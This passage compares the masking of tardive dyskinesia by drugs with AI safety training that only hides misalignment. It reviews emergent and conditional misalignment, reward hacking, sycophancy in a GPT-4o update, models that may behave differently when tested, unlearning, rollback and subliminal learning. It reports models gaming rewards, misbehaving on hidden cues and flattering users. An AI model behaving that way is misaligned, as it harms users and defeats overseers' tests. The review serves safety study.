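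Polizos and colleagues first described withdrawal dyskinesia in 1973, in children who had abruptly stopped an antipsychotic after long use. According to *Amisulpride withdrawal dyskinesia*, it usually starts within days or weeks of stopping, and the likely cause is a temporary excess of dopamine activity. *Oral Dyskinesia in a Pediatric Patient* gives one to two months as the usual time to improvement. It also notes that in some studies withdrawal dyskinesia predicted tardive dyskinesia in patients who took antipsychotics long term, so even a temporary reaction may indicate a higher risk of tardive dyskinesia.

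The review *Deprescribing psychotropic medicines for behaviours that challenge in people with intellectual disabilities* covers two studies that show why follow-up matters. Wigal and colleagues found dyskinesia in 63% of inpatients who stopped antipsychotics, 29% of those who reduced the dose, and none of those whose dose stayed the same or rose. Swanson and colleagues found that dyskinesia scores rose after patients stopped risperidone but were back at baseline six months later. Some of Wigal's cases may also have been temporary, and a doctor cannot tell when the movements appear whether they will last.

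### Drugs that treat TD by reducing dopamine release

Doctors can also suppress TD with a second drug. A protein called VMAT2 loads dopamine into the small packets, called vesicles, from which nerve cells release it. VMAT2 inhibitors block this loading, so the cells release less dopamine and oversensitive receptors get less stimulation. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two of these inhibitors, valbenazine and deutetrabenazine, for TD in 2017. Patients can take either one alongside an antipsychotic.

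Patients show little sign of developing tolerance to these drugs. Hauser, Barkay and colleagues (2022) followed 337 patients for up to three years in *Long-Term Deutetrabenazine Treatment for Tardive Dyskinesia Is Associated With Sustained Benefits*. The average score on the AIMS, a 28-point scale of abnormal movements, had fallen by 3.6 points at week 6 and by 6.6 at week 145, while the average dose barely changed after week 15. Almost half the patients left the study, but the improvement also grew over time among those who stayed. Patients knew they were taking deutetrabenazine and there was no placebo group, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the drug. Improvement on the drug also can't show whether the underlying disorder was getting better.

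### What happened when patients stopped valbenazine

Trials that stop the drug and keep measuring can help answer that question. In KINECT 3, patients took valbenazine or a placebo for six weeks. Those who continued took valbenazine for another 42 weeks, then went four weeks without it. About 85% were also taking an antipsychotic, and the average AIMS score at the start was about 10.

By week 48, the dyskinesia score had fallen by 3.0 points on 40 mg of valbenazine a day and by 4.8 on 80 mg (Factor, Remington and colleagues, 2017, *The Effects of Valbenazine in Participants with Tardive Dyskinesia*). *Characterizing Treatment Effects of Valbenazine for Tardive Dyskinesia* (Correll, Cutler and colleagues, 2019) gives results before and after the four weeks off the drug.

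| Measure | Daily dose | Week 48, on valbenazine | Week 52, off valbenazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in AIMS score | 40 mg | 23.7% | 2.3% |
| Average improvement in AIMS score | 80 mg | 39.4% | 2.0% |
| Patients scoring 0 or 1 in every body area | 40 mg | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| Patients scoring 0 or 1 in every body area | 80 mg | 36.5% | 9.8% |

The average improvement had almost vanished within a month of the end of treatment. Two movement specialists scored videos of the patients without knowing which visit each video came from, so the raters' expectations can't explain the change. Of the 198 patients who entered the extension, 74 left before week 48, which may make the results during treatment look too good. But 121 of the 124 who finished treatment came back at week 52, so dropouts explain little of the decline.

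In a Japanese trial with a similar design, scores also improved up to week 48 and were back at baseline four weeks after treatment ended (Horiguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2022, *Efficacy and safety of valbenazine in Japanese patients with tardive dyskinesia*).

*Valbenazine Improves Tardive Dyskinesia With or Without Concomitant Antipsychotic Therapy* (Dunayevich, Marder and colleagues, 2023) pooled both trials with a third, KINECT 4, and suggests that the return is not always complete. Among patients taking an antipsychotic at the start, scores were 6.1 points below baseline at week 48 and still 2.1 points below it at week 52. Among those not taking one, scores were 6.5 points below baseline at week 48 and 1.4 points below it at week 52.

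*Effects of Valbenazine on Tardive Dyskinesia After Treatment Withdrawal* (Jimenez, Cicero and colleagues, 2021) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the masking account. All patients took valbenazine for eight weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 117 of them to continue or to switch to a placebo for another eight weeks. Scores in the placebo group rose by only 0.7 points after the switch and ended 3.2 points lower than before treatment, so roughly four fifths of the improvement remained. Patients who stayed on valbenazine ended 5.5 points below their starting score.

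Some of the lasting improvement may not have come from the drug. Patients often join trials when their symptoms are unusually bad and then improve anyway, and the first eight weeks had no placebo group to measure this effect. However, scores in the Japanese trial's placebo group barely changed in six weeks, so this does not fully explain the improvement. Schroader (2024) reports in *Impact of valbenazine on physical, psychological, and functional health* that quality-of-life scores in the same withdrawal trial were at or near baseline four weeks after treatment ended. Together, the trials suggest that valbenazine mostly masks TD, though some patients may get a benefit that lasts at least a couple of months.

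### A "remission" measured on the drug

In 2025 Neurocrine Biosciences, which makes valbenazine, presented a new analysis of KINECT 4 in which 61 of the 103 patients who completed treatment (59.2%) reached "remission". *Remission of Tardive Dyskinesia in Patients Receiving Long-Term Valbenazine Treatment* (Cutler, Bahroo and colleagues, 2025) defined this as a score of 0 or 1 in all seven body areas at week 48. The patients were still taking the drug. Cutler and colleagues state this clearly and call the threshold a "potential" one, but the distinction between remission on the drug and remission without it is easy to miss. *New 48-Week Remission Data on Ingrezza for the Treatment of Tardive Dyskinesia* (Kuntz, 2025) describes the drug as effective at "inducing TD remission".

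The 59.2% figure also excludes patients who dropped out. Matthews says that 167 people entered the trial, so the 61 in remission were about 37% of them. Some of those who left might have met the threshold too, but nobody knows how many. The threshold also allows some remaining movement, since a patient who scored 1 in every area would have a total of 7.

Correll and colleagues applied the same threshold to KINECT 3 and called it a "complete response". At week 6, 13.0% of patients on placebo met it, compared with 14.3% on 40 mg of valbenazine and 24.3% on 80 mg. Neither dose differed from placebo by a statistically significant amount. The share rose with longer treatment but fell to about 10% in both dose groups after four weeks off the drug.

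The rate may have been higher in KINECT 4 partly because the clinicians who scored the movements worked at the trial sites and knew that every patient was taking valbenazine. Average scores fell by 10.2 to 11.0 points, more than twice as much as in KINECT 3.

Controlling symptoms well still helps someone who has trouble eating or speaking. Doctors also use "remission" for other illnesses that are kept under control with medicine. But "remission on treatment" would be more accurate for TD, because most patients would probably need to keep taking the drug.

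### Emergent misalignment

Similarly, training may remove an AI model's disposition to behave badly, or it may only stop the behaviour in the settings where developers test for it. The model would pass the tests in either case.

Research on emergent misalignment has made this question easier to study. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when users in the data asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

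In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to prevent or reverse the effect and found that they often hid it instead of removing it. The models behaved well on the usual test questions but badly when a question resembled the harmful training data.

One remedy is to mix the harmful data with ordinary, helpful conversations. The researchers tested the resulting models on the usual questions, then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

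| Model | Misaligned answers to the usual questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | Same questions in the coding format, 20% insecure code | Same questions in the coding format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

One model gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time in the coding format, but a test without that format would have shown almost no misalignment. The amount of harmful data also predicted the risk on particular questions poorly. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further.

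A topic can also be the trigger. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness with no mention of fish or the sea.

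In the experiment closest to ordinary safety training, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, then tried to correct them by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the educational data that had seemed harmless in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained on those data showed significant misalignment when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, a cue the original tests had not included.

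These remedies often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary questions and reduced it when the cues were present, so they partly treated the problem and partly masked it. The experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers chose cues from data they had written themselves. A developer who doesn't know which harmful examples are in a huge training set would find it much harder to choose the right cues.

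### Safety training after reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result from a more realistic setting, using environments from the company's production training. Models learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and this led to broader misalignment. Ordinary safety training then improved their behaviour in chat more than in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. Dubiński and colleagues treat this as an earlier case of conditional misalignment.

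A likely explanation is that the safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so the model learned to behave well in conversations. If so, adding agentic tasks to both the safety training and the tests would probably help, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in a third kind of setting.

Anthropic has also used a preventive measure called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, such as permission to exploit the scoring. This makes the model less likely to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the method prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but the added instruction became a trigger for misbehaviour. Instructions with a similar form could also trigger it, even when they were innocent or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but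 still present when the models trained on their own responses or on examples that included reasoning.

### Knowledge that unlearning may only hide

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as private information or dangerous technical details. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which aims to eliminate all influence of the chosen data, from approximate unlearning, which aims for only partial removal. The most direct exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is often too expensive for large language models.

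Approximate unlearning methods can leave much of the knowledge in a model's weights, even if the model no longer uses it to answer questions. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reviews evidence that models which perform badly on questions about supposedly forgotten material can quickly regain that knowledge. Poor performance on those questions is therefore weak evidence of deletion.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep, so *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* classifies the results by reversibility and collateral damage. A developer who tries harder to remove knowledge permanently may make the model worse at other things. Masking may be an acceptable compromise for stopping casual misuse, but it is a poor basis for promising that private data are gone.

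### The mask and the cause

A D2 blocker can both cause TD and hide it. In most of the AI examples, however, insecure code or reward hacking produced the misalignment, and later safety training suppressed some of its signs. Safety training in these cases is more like valbenazine, which suppresses movements that another drug caused.

This difference affects what a developer should do. Raising the dose of a D2 blocker may hide TD while adding to its cause. The experiments give no evidence that more safety training makes the hidden misalignment worse, and the danger is that a developer stops looking for it after a clean test.

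Masked TD emerges when the dose falls, but a change of setting is enough to reveal conditional misalignment, even though the safety training is still in the weights. A model could therefore misbehave on its first day of use if a user happened to supply the right cue.

Some interventions might both cause a harm and hide it. Fukui's silent filter, which seemed to encourage the remarks it blocked, may be one example. A closer match to TD would be the earlier example of a model that learns to write fuller answers because a filter cuts them short. No published experiment seems to have shown this happening in a deployed language model.

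### A withdrawal test for models

A developer could look for masked harm by removing an intervention from a copy of the system and measuring how the copy behaves. The copy would need to include any stored memory as well as the weights. How feasible this is depends on the intervention.

| Intervention | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|
| Instruction, filter or steering vector | Yes, by switching it off |
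| Separate LoRA adapter | Yes, by detaching the added weights |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of the whole network | Not directly, but the developer can compare the model with an earlier checkpoint |
| Choice of pre-training data | Only by training another model on different data |

Comparing checkpoints is less informative than switching an intervention off, because the earlier checkpoint also lacks everything else the model has learned since. To isolate the effect of one stage of training, the developer would have to go back to the earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training without that stage, which could be expensive.

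If a system learns during use, the developer should test a copy of it in two steps. The first is to switch off the intervention while learning is paused, which shows what the intervention was hiding at that moment. The second is to let the copy resume learning and test it repeatedly. A change that fades would resemble withdrawal dyskinesia, and one that stays would resemble TD.

The second part needs to last long enough. *An Open-Label, Long-Term Safety Study of SD-809 (Deutetrabenazine)* (EU Clinical Trials Register, 2021) switched some patients from deutetrabenazine to a placebo for only one week. Their scores differed by 0.6 points from those of patients who stayed on the drug, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drug's effect might have outlasted the week, or the trial of 128 people might have been too small to detect the loss of that effect.

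The tests should also cover varied settings, including ones that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe when the right cues were missing. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, which makes a finding of no harm harder to trust.

An increase in bad behaviour after withdrawal doesn't prove that the intervention caused it. TD returns when patients stop taking valbenazine, but valbenazine didn't cause it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are unsafe before the developer adds a filter. The model keeps learning for six months with the filter on, and when the developer removes it from a copy, 5% of answers are unsafe. To tell whether the filter caused the increase, the developer would need a second copy that had learned from comparable use for six months without the filter. If 5% of that copy's answers were also unsafe, the filter only hid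 the increase. If 2% were, the filter probably caused it.

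## Harm that remains after the intervention stops

A harm that becomes apparent when an intervention ends may fade within weeks or last for years. A harm is persistent if it continues after its cause is gone. Calling it irreversible is a stronger claim, because it means that no available means can undo it.

Doctors can test whether a harm persists by stopping the drug and waiting, but whether it is irreversible also depends on which treatments exist. Loss of sight from cataracts was permanent until surgeons learned to remove the clouded lens. Cost matters too, because a treatment doesn't help a patient who can't afford it. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible should therefore say which treatments they are considering and at what cost.

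A tardive disorder can also be treatable but irreversible, because a treatment can suppress symptoms without undoing the harm. Valbenazine mostly masks TD, so Matthews suggests that treatment may need to continue. Surgeons can also treat tardive disorders with deep brain stimulation, implanting electrodes in the globus pallidus internus, a region that receives signals from the striatum. *Long-term effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation in tardive dystonia* describes it as effective for dystonia that drugs don't relieve. *Treatable Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders Not to Be Missed* cites a study in which patients with tardive dystonia, a late disorder of sustained muscle contractions, had a lasting improvement of 50%. But improvement with the stimulator running doesn't show that the underlying fault has gone.

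### What happens when patients stop the drug

The most direct evidence comes from people who permanently stopped taking D2 blockers. *Tardive Syndromes are Rarely Reversible after Discontinuing Dopamine Receptor Blocking Agents* (Zutshi, Cloud and Factor, 2014) is a retrospective study of 108 such patients from a university movement disorder clinic. All had a tardive syndrome, a category that includes TD and related late disorders. Most had no psychosis and had taken second-generation antipsychotics for a mood disorder or metoclopramide for a stomach complaint.

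The disorder went away in only 13% of the patients (about 14 people), including 2% (about two people) who recovered without medical treatment. None of the clinical variables the researchers examined predicted who would recover.

The recoveries with treatment are hard to interpret. If a patient's movements disappeared on a drug that suppresses them and the patient kept taking it, the drug may have been masking the disorder, so some of the 13% may not have fully recovered.

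Referral bias works in the other direction. People whose movements fade soon after they stop the drug have little reason to see a specialist, so a specialist clinic sees mostly the cases that last. Suppose that 100 people with TD stop their drugs and 40 recover before being referred. The clinic sees the other 60, of whom 8 recover, and reports a remission rate of 13%, although 48% of all 100 recovered. Zutshi and colleagues acknowledge that their retrospective design may have led them to underestimate remission, and they call for prospective trials in people who can safely stop the drug.

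Published remission rates range from about 2% to 33%. The long-term study of deep brain stimulation cites earlier work with a narrower range, 2 to 12% up to four years after patients stopped or reduced their drugs. It also cites a review in which more than half of cases were irreversible after withdrawal, so the share of patients who recovered could have been well above 12%. The studies differ in who took part, whether patients stopped completely and how long the researchers followed them. Remission can come as late as a few years after the last dose, according to *Treatable Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders Not to Be Missed*, so a study that ends after six months will count some slow recoveries as permanent cases.

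Some studies use "persistent" in a weaker sense. Bakker, de Groot and colleagues (2011), in *Long-Stay Psychiatric Patients*, found that 28.4% of 194 patients with severe, long-term mental illness had persistent TD, meaning that they met the criteria at two consecutive examinations at least three months apart. At each examination, 89% to 98.5% of the patients were taking antipsychotics and 30% to 37% had TD, so most patients who had it once had it again. This is good evidence that TD is fairly stable during treatment, but little evidence about what happens after treatment stops.

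### What the randomised trials found

Randomised trials avoid referral bias because patients are chosen at random to stop the drug. Cochrane's *Antipsychotic-reduction and/or cessation and antipsychotics as specific treatments for tardive dyskinesia*, a 2018 systematic review, covers 13 trials with 711 people who already had TD. It found no convincing evidence that reducing or stopping antipsychotics helps.

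The trials were also too small and too short to show that lowering the dose doesn't help. Only two trials, with 17 people in total, compared a lower dose with an unchanged one. Patients on the lower dose were 0.42 times as likely to go without a clinically important improvement, but the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.04, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none.

In another trial, with 42 people, patients who switched to risperidone, an antipsychotic that blocks D2 receptors, were less than half as likely to show no improvement in their TD as those who stopped antipsychotics and took a placebo. Masking would produce the same result even if risperidone didn't treat the underlying TD, since risperidone suppresses the movements and stopping antipsychotics can make them temporarily worse. To distinguish masking from lasting improvement, the researchers would have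 had to follow both groups for much longer and then withdraw the risperidone.

### Cases that reversed

Some patients do recover soon after a change of drug. *Reversible aripiprazole-induced tardive dyskinesia* (Alshahrani, Althagafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three women in Saudi Arabia whose involuntary movements went away and had not come back a year later.

| Patient's age | Exposure to aripiprazole before the movements | Change in treatment | Time to recovery | Antipsychotic during the year of follow-up |
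|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | About four and a half years | Stopped aripiprazole gradually | 2 months | Quetiapine at the same dose as before |
| 62 | 6 months | Stopped aripiprazole and raised quetiapine from 200 to 300 mg | 1 month | Quetiapine |
| 26 | About a year of tablets, then one long-acting injection | Stopped aripiprazole | About 2 months | Aripiprazole tablets again |

All three took antipsychotics during the year, so the drugs may have masked their movements. That is unlikely for the first patient. She stopped aripiprazole while her quetiapine dose stayed the same, so her D2 receptors were probably less occupied than before. Lower occupancy should make masked movements worse, but hers disappeared. The third patient's recovery is less informative because she may not have had TD. Her jaw clenching and twisting neck after a sudden dose increase look more like acute dystonia, which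 normally resolves.

Alshahrani and colleagues also searched for earlier reports on aripiprazole. They found three in which the movements improved after doctors reduced or stopped the drug without adding a lasting second treatment, and several in which patients improved after switching to quetiapine. Many other reports describe an irreversible course. In one, a man's movements continued after he stopped aripiprazole, four further treatments failed, and he improved only with deep brain stimulation. Case reports can show that recovery happens but not how often, because doctors are more likely to publish a surprising recovery than an ordinary one.

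TD is irreversible in some patients, given present treatments, but not in all. The third premise of the argument from TD is only that the disorder often remains after patients stop taking the drug, and the evidence supports that well. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often it remains in ordinary patients, especially those whose doctors notice it early.

### Restoring a model exactly

The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a developer can restore a saved checkpoint, even years later. The restored model assigns the same probabilities to the same text as before, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Even a drug that cured TD would repair the striatum without returning it to its earlier state.

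To restore a model exactly, the developer needs a copy from before the harm began and a way to check that the copy is clean. If the system has a memory, added LoRA weights or standing instructions, the developer may have to restore those too. If the harm came from pre-training, no earlier checkpoint will be both clean and useful, and the developer may have to train a new model from scratch.

A rollback also removes everything else the model has learned since. A patient who could restore their brain to its state before the first tablet would lose years of memories along with the TD. A developer can at least keep the newer version to study, or use it for tasks the harm doesn't affect.

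### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI carried out a very large rollback, withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had released on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

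By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

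Before release, the model had scored well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

Rolling back was easy in this case because the fault was obvious within days, the previous version was recent, and OpenAI controlled the service through which people used the model. If the same change had built up over two years, the last good version might have been so outdated that users would have resisted going back to it. OpenAI would then have had to choose between an old model without the fault and a more capable one with it.

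Replacing the weights may not have removed every trace of the sycophancy from the product either. OpenAI noted that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Changing the model would not delete text that ChatGPT had saved about a user during those days.

### The cost of going back

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and saves a copy every 10,000. A harm begins at step 42,000, but the developer doesn't discover it until step 100,000. The last copy saved before the harm began is from step 40,000, so rolling back to it discards 60,000 steps of training. If the full run took 50 days, repeating those steps would take 30 days.

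The delay in finding the harm accounts for 58,000 of the lost steps. The other 2,000 are the steps between the last saved copy and the start of the harm, so saving copies more often would make little difference. If the developer had found the harm at step 52,000, the loss would have been 12,000 steps.

The developer may not know when the harm began. For example, it may be too slight for the available tests to detect before step 65,000.

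| Situation | Copy that the developer restores | Training lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows that the harm began at step 42,000 | Step 40,000 | 60,000 steps | Clean model |
| The developer trusts the tests | Step 60,000 | 40,000 steps | Harmed model that passes the tests |
| The developer goes back 30,000 steps further to be safe | Step 30,000 | 70,000 steps | Clean model |
| The developer kept only the five latest copies | None is clean | 100,000 steps | Training starts again |

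Trusting the tests looks like the least work but has the worst outcome, because the restored copy already contains the harm, which will probably grow again.

If the test is reliable, the developer can find the last clean version by running it at most four times. There are ten candidates, the starting model and the nine copies up to step 90,000. Each time, the developer tests a copy near the middle of the remaining candidates and rules out about half of them. This works only if the harm, once it begins, is present in every later copy. A harm that comes and goes, as TD does during short appointments, could send the search in the wrong direction.

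Storing old copies of a large model costs little compared with training it. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so ten copies need about two terabytes. A copy from which training can resume exactly is several times larger, because it also includes the running averages that the training method uses, but even copies of this size add little to the cost of training.

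Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove the cause of the harm, which will probably return if the developer repeats the same 60,000 steps on the same data. The developer also has to find out what produced the harm, or at least change the training. If the model learns from live use, users produced the data from step 42,000 onwards while talking to a harmed model, and their reactions may reflect the harm. The developer might have to discard those data and collect new ones.

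### Repair by further training

Fine-tuning the harmed model may take much less work than restoring an old one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it further on correct answers and measured its behaviour on 44 questions that might bring out malicious replies.

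Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in 35 steps, and the remainder was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The researchers give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, so the repair took between a fiftieth and a thirtieth as much data as had caused the misalignment.

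They trace this ease to pre-training, during which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, they found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models. Training on insecure code seems to strengthen a character that the model had already learned to imitate, and training on a few good examples weakens it again.

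Later results from other models are consistent with this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original misalignment rates. If the explanation is right, repair is easy because training has little to change, but the bad behaviour may also be easy to bring back because the character is still in the model after the repair.

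The repair may also be less complete than it appears from the scores. On a wider set of tests, further training made every kind of misbehaviour less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour, while training on the original subject does more to reverse the damage. Dubiński and colleagues later found that apparently repaired models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

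Wang and colleagues say their results apply only to this type of misalignment. The damage was also recent and came from a single brief round of training. A harm that developed over 58,000 steps, alongside many useful changes, might be much harder to remove without affecting those changes. Repairs that depend on learning might also work poorly on a network that had lost plasticity.

A developer can roll the model back to a saved copy, fine-tune it to remove the harm, or combine the two. A rollback is expensive but certain to remove a change that arose after the copy was saved. Fine-tuning costs very little, but the developer then has to show that the harm is gone and not just hidden. The developer could sensibly use the saved copy to check whether the repaired model behaves like it in a wide range of settings.

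### Models that return to earlier behaviour

Further training can also undo changes that a developer wanted to keep. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that a safety-trained model tends to return towards its pre-training behaviour when someone fine-tunes it again.

One experiment compared continuing a model's fine-tuning with reversing it. The researchers fine-tuned three pre-trained models and saved each at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers to continue the fine-tuning, and later versions on earlier versions' answers to reverse it. Across three models, three datasets and three pairs of stages, they made 27 comparisons, and the training error was lower when reversing the fine-tuning in all of them. The difference was sometimes clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and sometimes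 tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.

In another experiment, they trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but got worse faster, and they ended up less safe than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. Tests with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was faster in larger models (three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pre-training (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

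Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each kind of behaviour. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory,

(size of dataset) × (how far the model moves away from it)

is roughly the same for every dataset when new training disturbs the model. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model moves 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pre-training data.

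The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. They also haven't tested elasticity through the whole course of pre-training and alignment. Unsafe examples teach a model to be unsafe whether or not it is elastic, so the fall in safety in their experiment doesn't by itself show a return to pre-training behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral material would be a cleaner test. The researchers cite earlier studies in which harmless data also weakened safety training, which fits their view.

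None of this means that a model drifts back on its own, since elasticity matters only when training continues.

Elasticity has mixed implications for the argument from TD. It suggests that harm from a brief round of fine-tuning will be easy to reverse, as it was in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, while harm from pre-training will be hard to reverse. TD looks different, because taking a drug for a few years can leave a change that the brain's much longer history doesn't correct. Elasticity could also cause a safety measure that depends on fine-tuning to wear off as a model keeps learning, in which case the lasting problem would be the loss of the protection rather than a side effect of it.

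### Traits passed on to other models

Restoring a model removes the fault from that model, but the fault may already have affected other models, later training data or people. These harms persist outside the model, so they differ from tardive dyskinesia, which persists in the treated patient.

Developers often train one model on the output of another, usually to make a smaller model behave like a larger one. The new model may copy faults that are visible in the output, and restoring the original model will not remove them from the new one. The original may also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning.

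Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in one of the original models, Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differed somewhat.

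Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. In their experiments, it appeared when student models were trained with LoRA, was strongest for adapters of intermediate size, and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that came before the question. A Qwen student trained by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instruction matched the one in training. With no instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original 8.9%.

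Researchers also disagree about which models can pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in size, random starting weights and the order of their training data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher's preference for cats transferred weakly to a Llama student, which named cats in a few percent of its answers. A Qwen student trained on the same million lists named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers.

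Laboratory experiments have shown that hidden transfer between models is possible, mostly with harmless preferences and under particular conditions. It is conjecture that a late harm in a commercial model would spread this way. Models are more likely to copy visible faults from the output they train on. A developer who knows which models trained on the faulty output can retrain its own, but not those that belong to other companies.

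### Generated text in later training data

Later models also learn from text that earlier models left on the internet. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which each model in a series trains on text from the one before. Quality fell with each generation, and rare material disappeared first. They called this model collapse.

Rare material disappears because of sampling. If a fact occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact or pass it on, so no later generation can recover it. Errors in what remains can also build up.

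The main reply is that nobody has to throw the old data away. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data at each generation with adding new generated data to everything that came before. For a simple statistical model, they showed that the error after *n* generations grows in proportion to *n* if the new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error stays below a limit proportional to

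1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations the factors are 10 and about 1.55. Experiments with small language models gave a similar contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder. The matter isn't entirely settled, since Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

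Model collapse is well established when models train only on each other's output. That is unlike ordinary practice, in which developers keep human writing and filter what they add. Collapse is also a general loss of quality, so it doesn't show that one model's particular harm would pass to its successors through the web.

The form of training text may affect whether it makes a model misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, the models didn't reliably become misaligned. Misalignment did appear, even across models, when the researchers turned the same content into artificial questions and answers. Saved conversations with a misbehaving assistant might therefore be more dangerous as training data than stories about one. This is a reasonable guess from a fine-tuning experiment, but nobody seems to have shown it happening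 through the web.

### Published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall downloaded copies or make people install a corrected version.

The original developer can't reverse a harm in published weights, because other people hold copies. Each of them can repair their copy or switch to a better one, but people who don't know about the harm will do neither, and others may prefer the harmful version.

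Publishing a model also makes its protections easier to remove. Ji and colleagues warn that if someone develops an efficient way to return a model to its behaviour before alignment, open models will become much easier to misuse. They also note that openness lets outside researchers find and fix weaknesses quickly. Public copies can help with restoration too, since an old version that many people have kept is unlikely to be lost.

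### Changes in people and institutions

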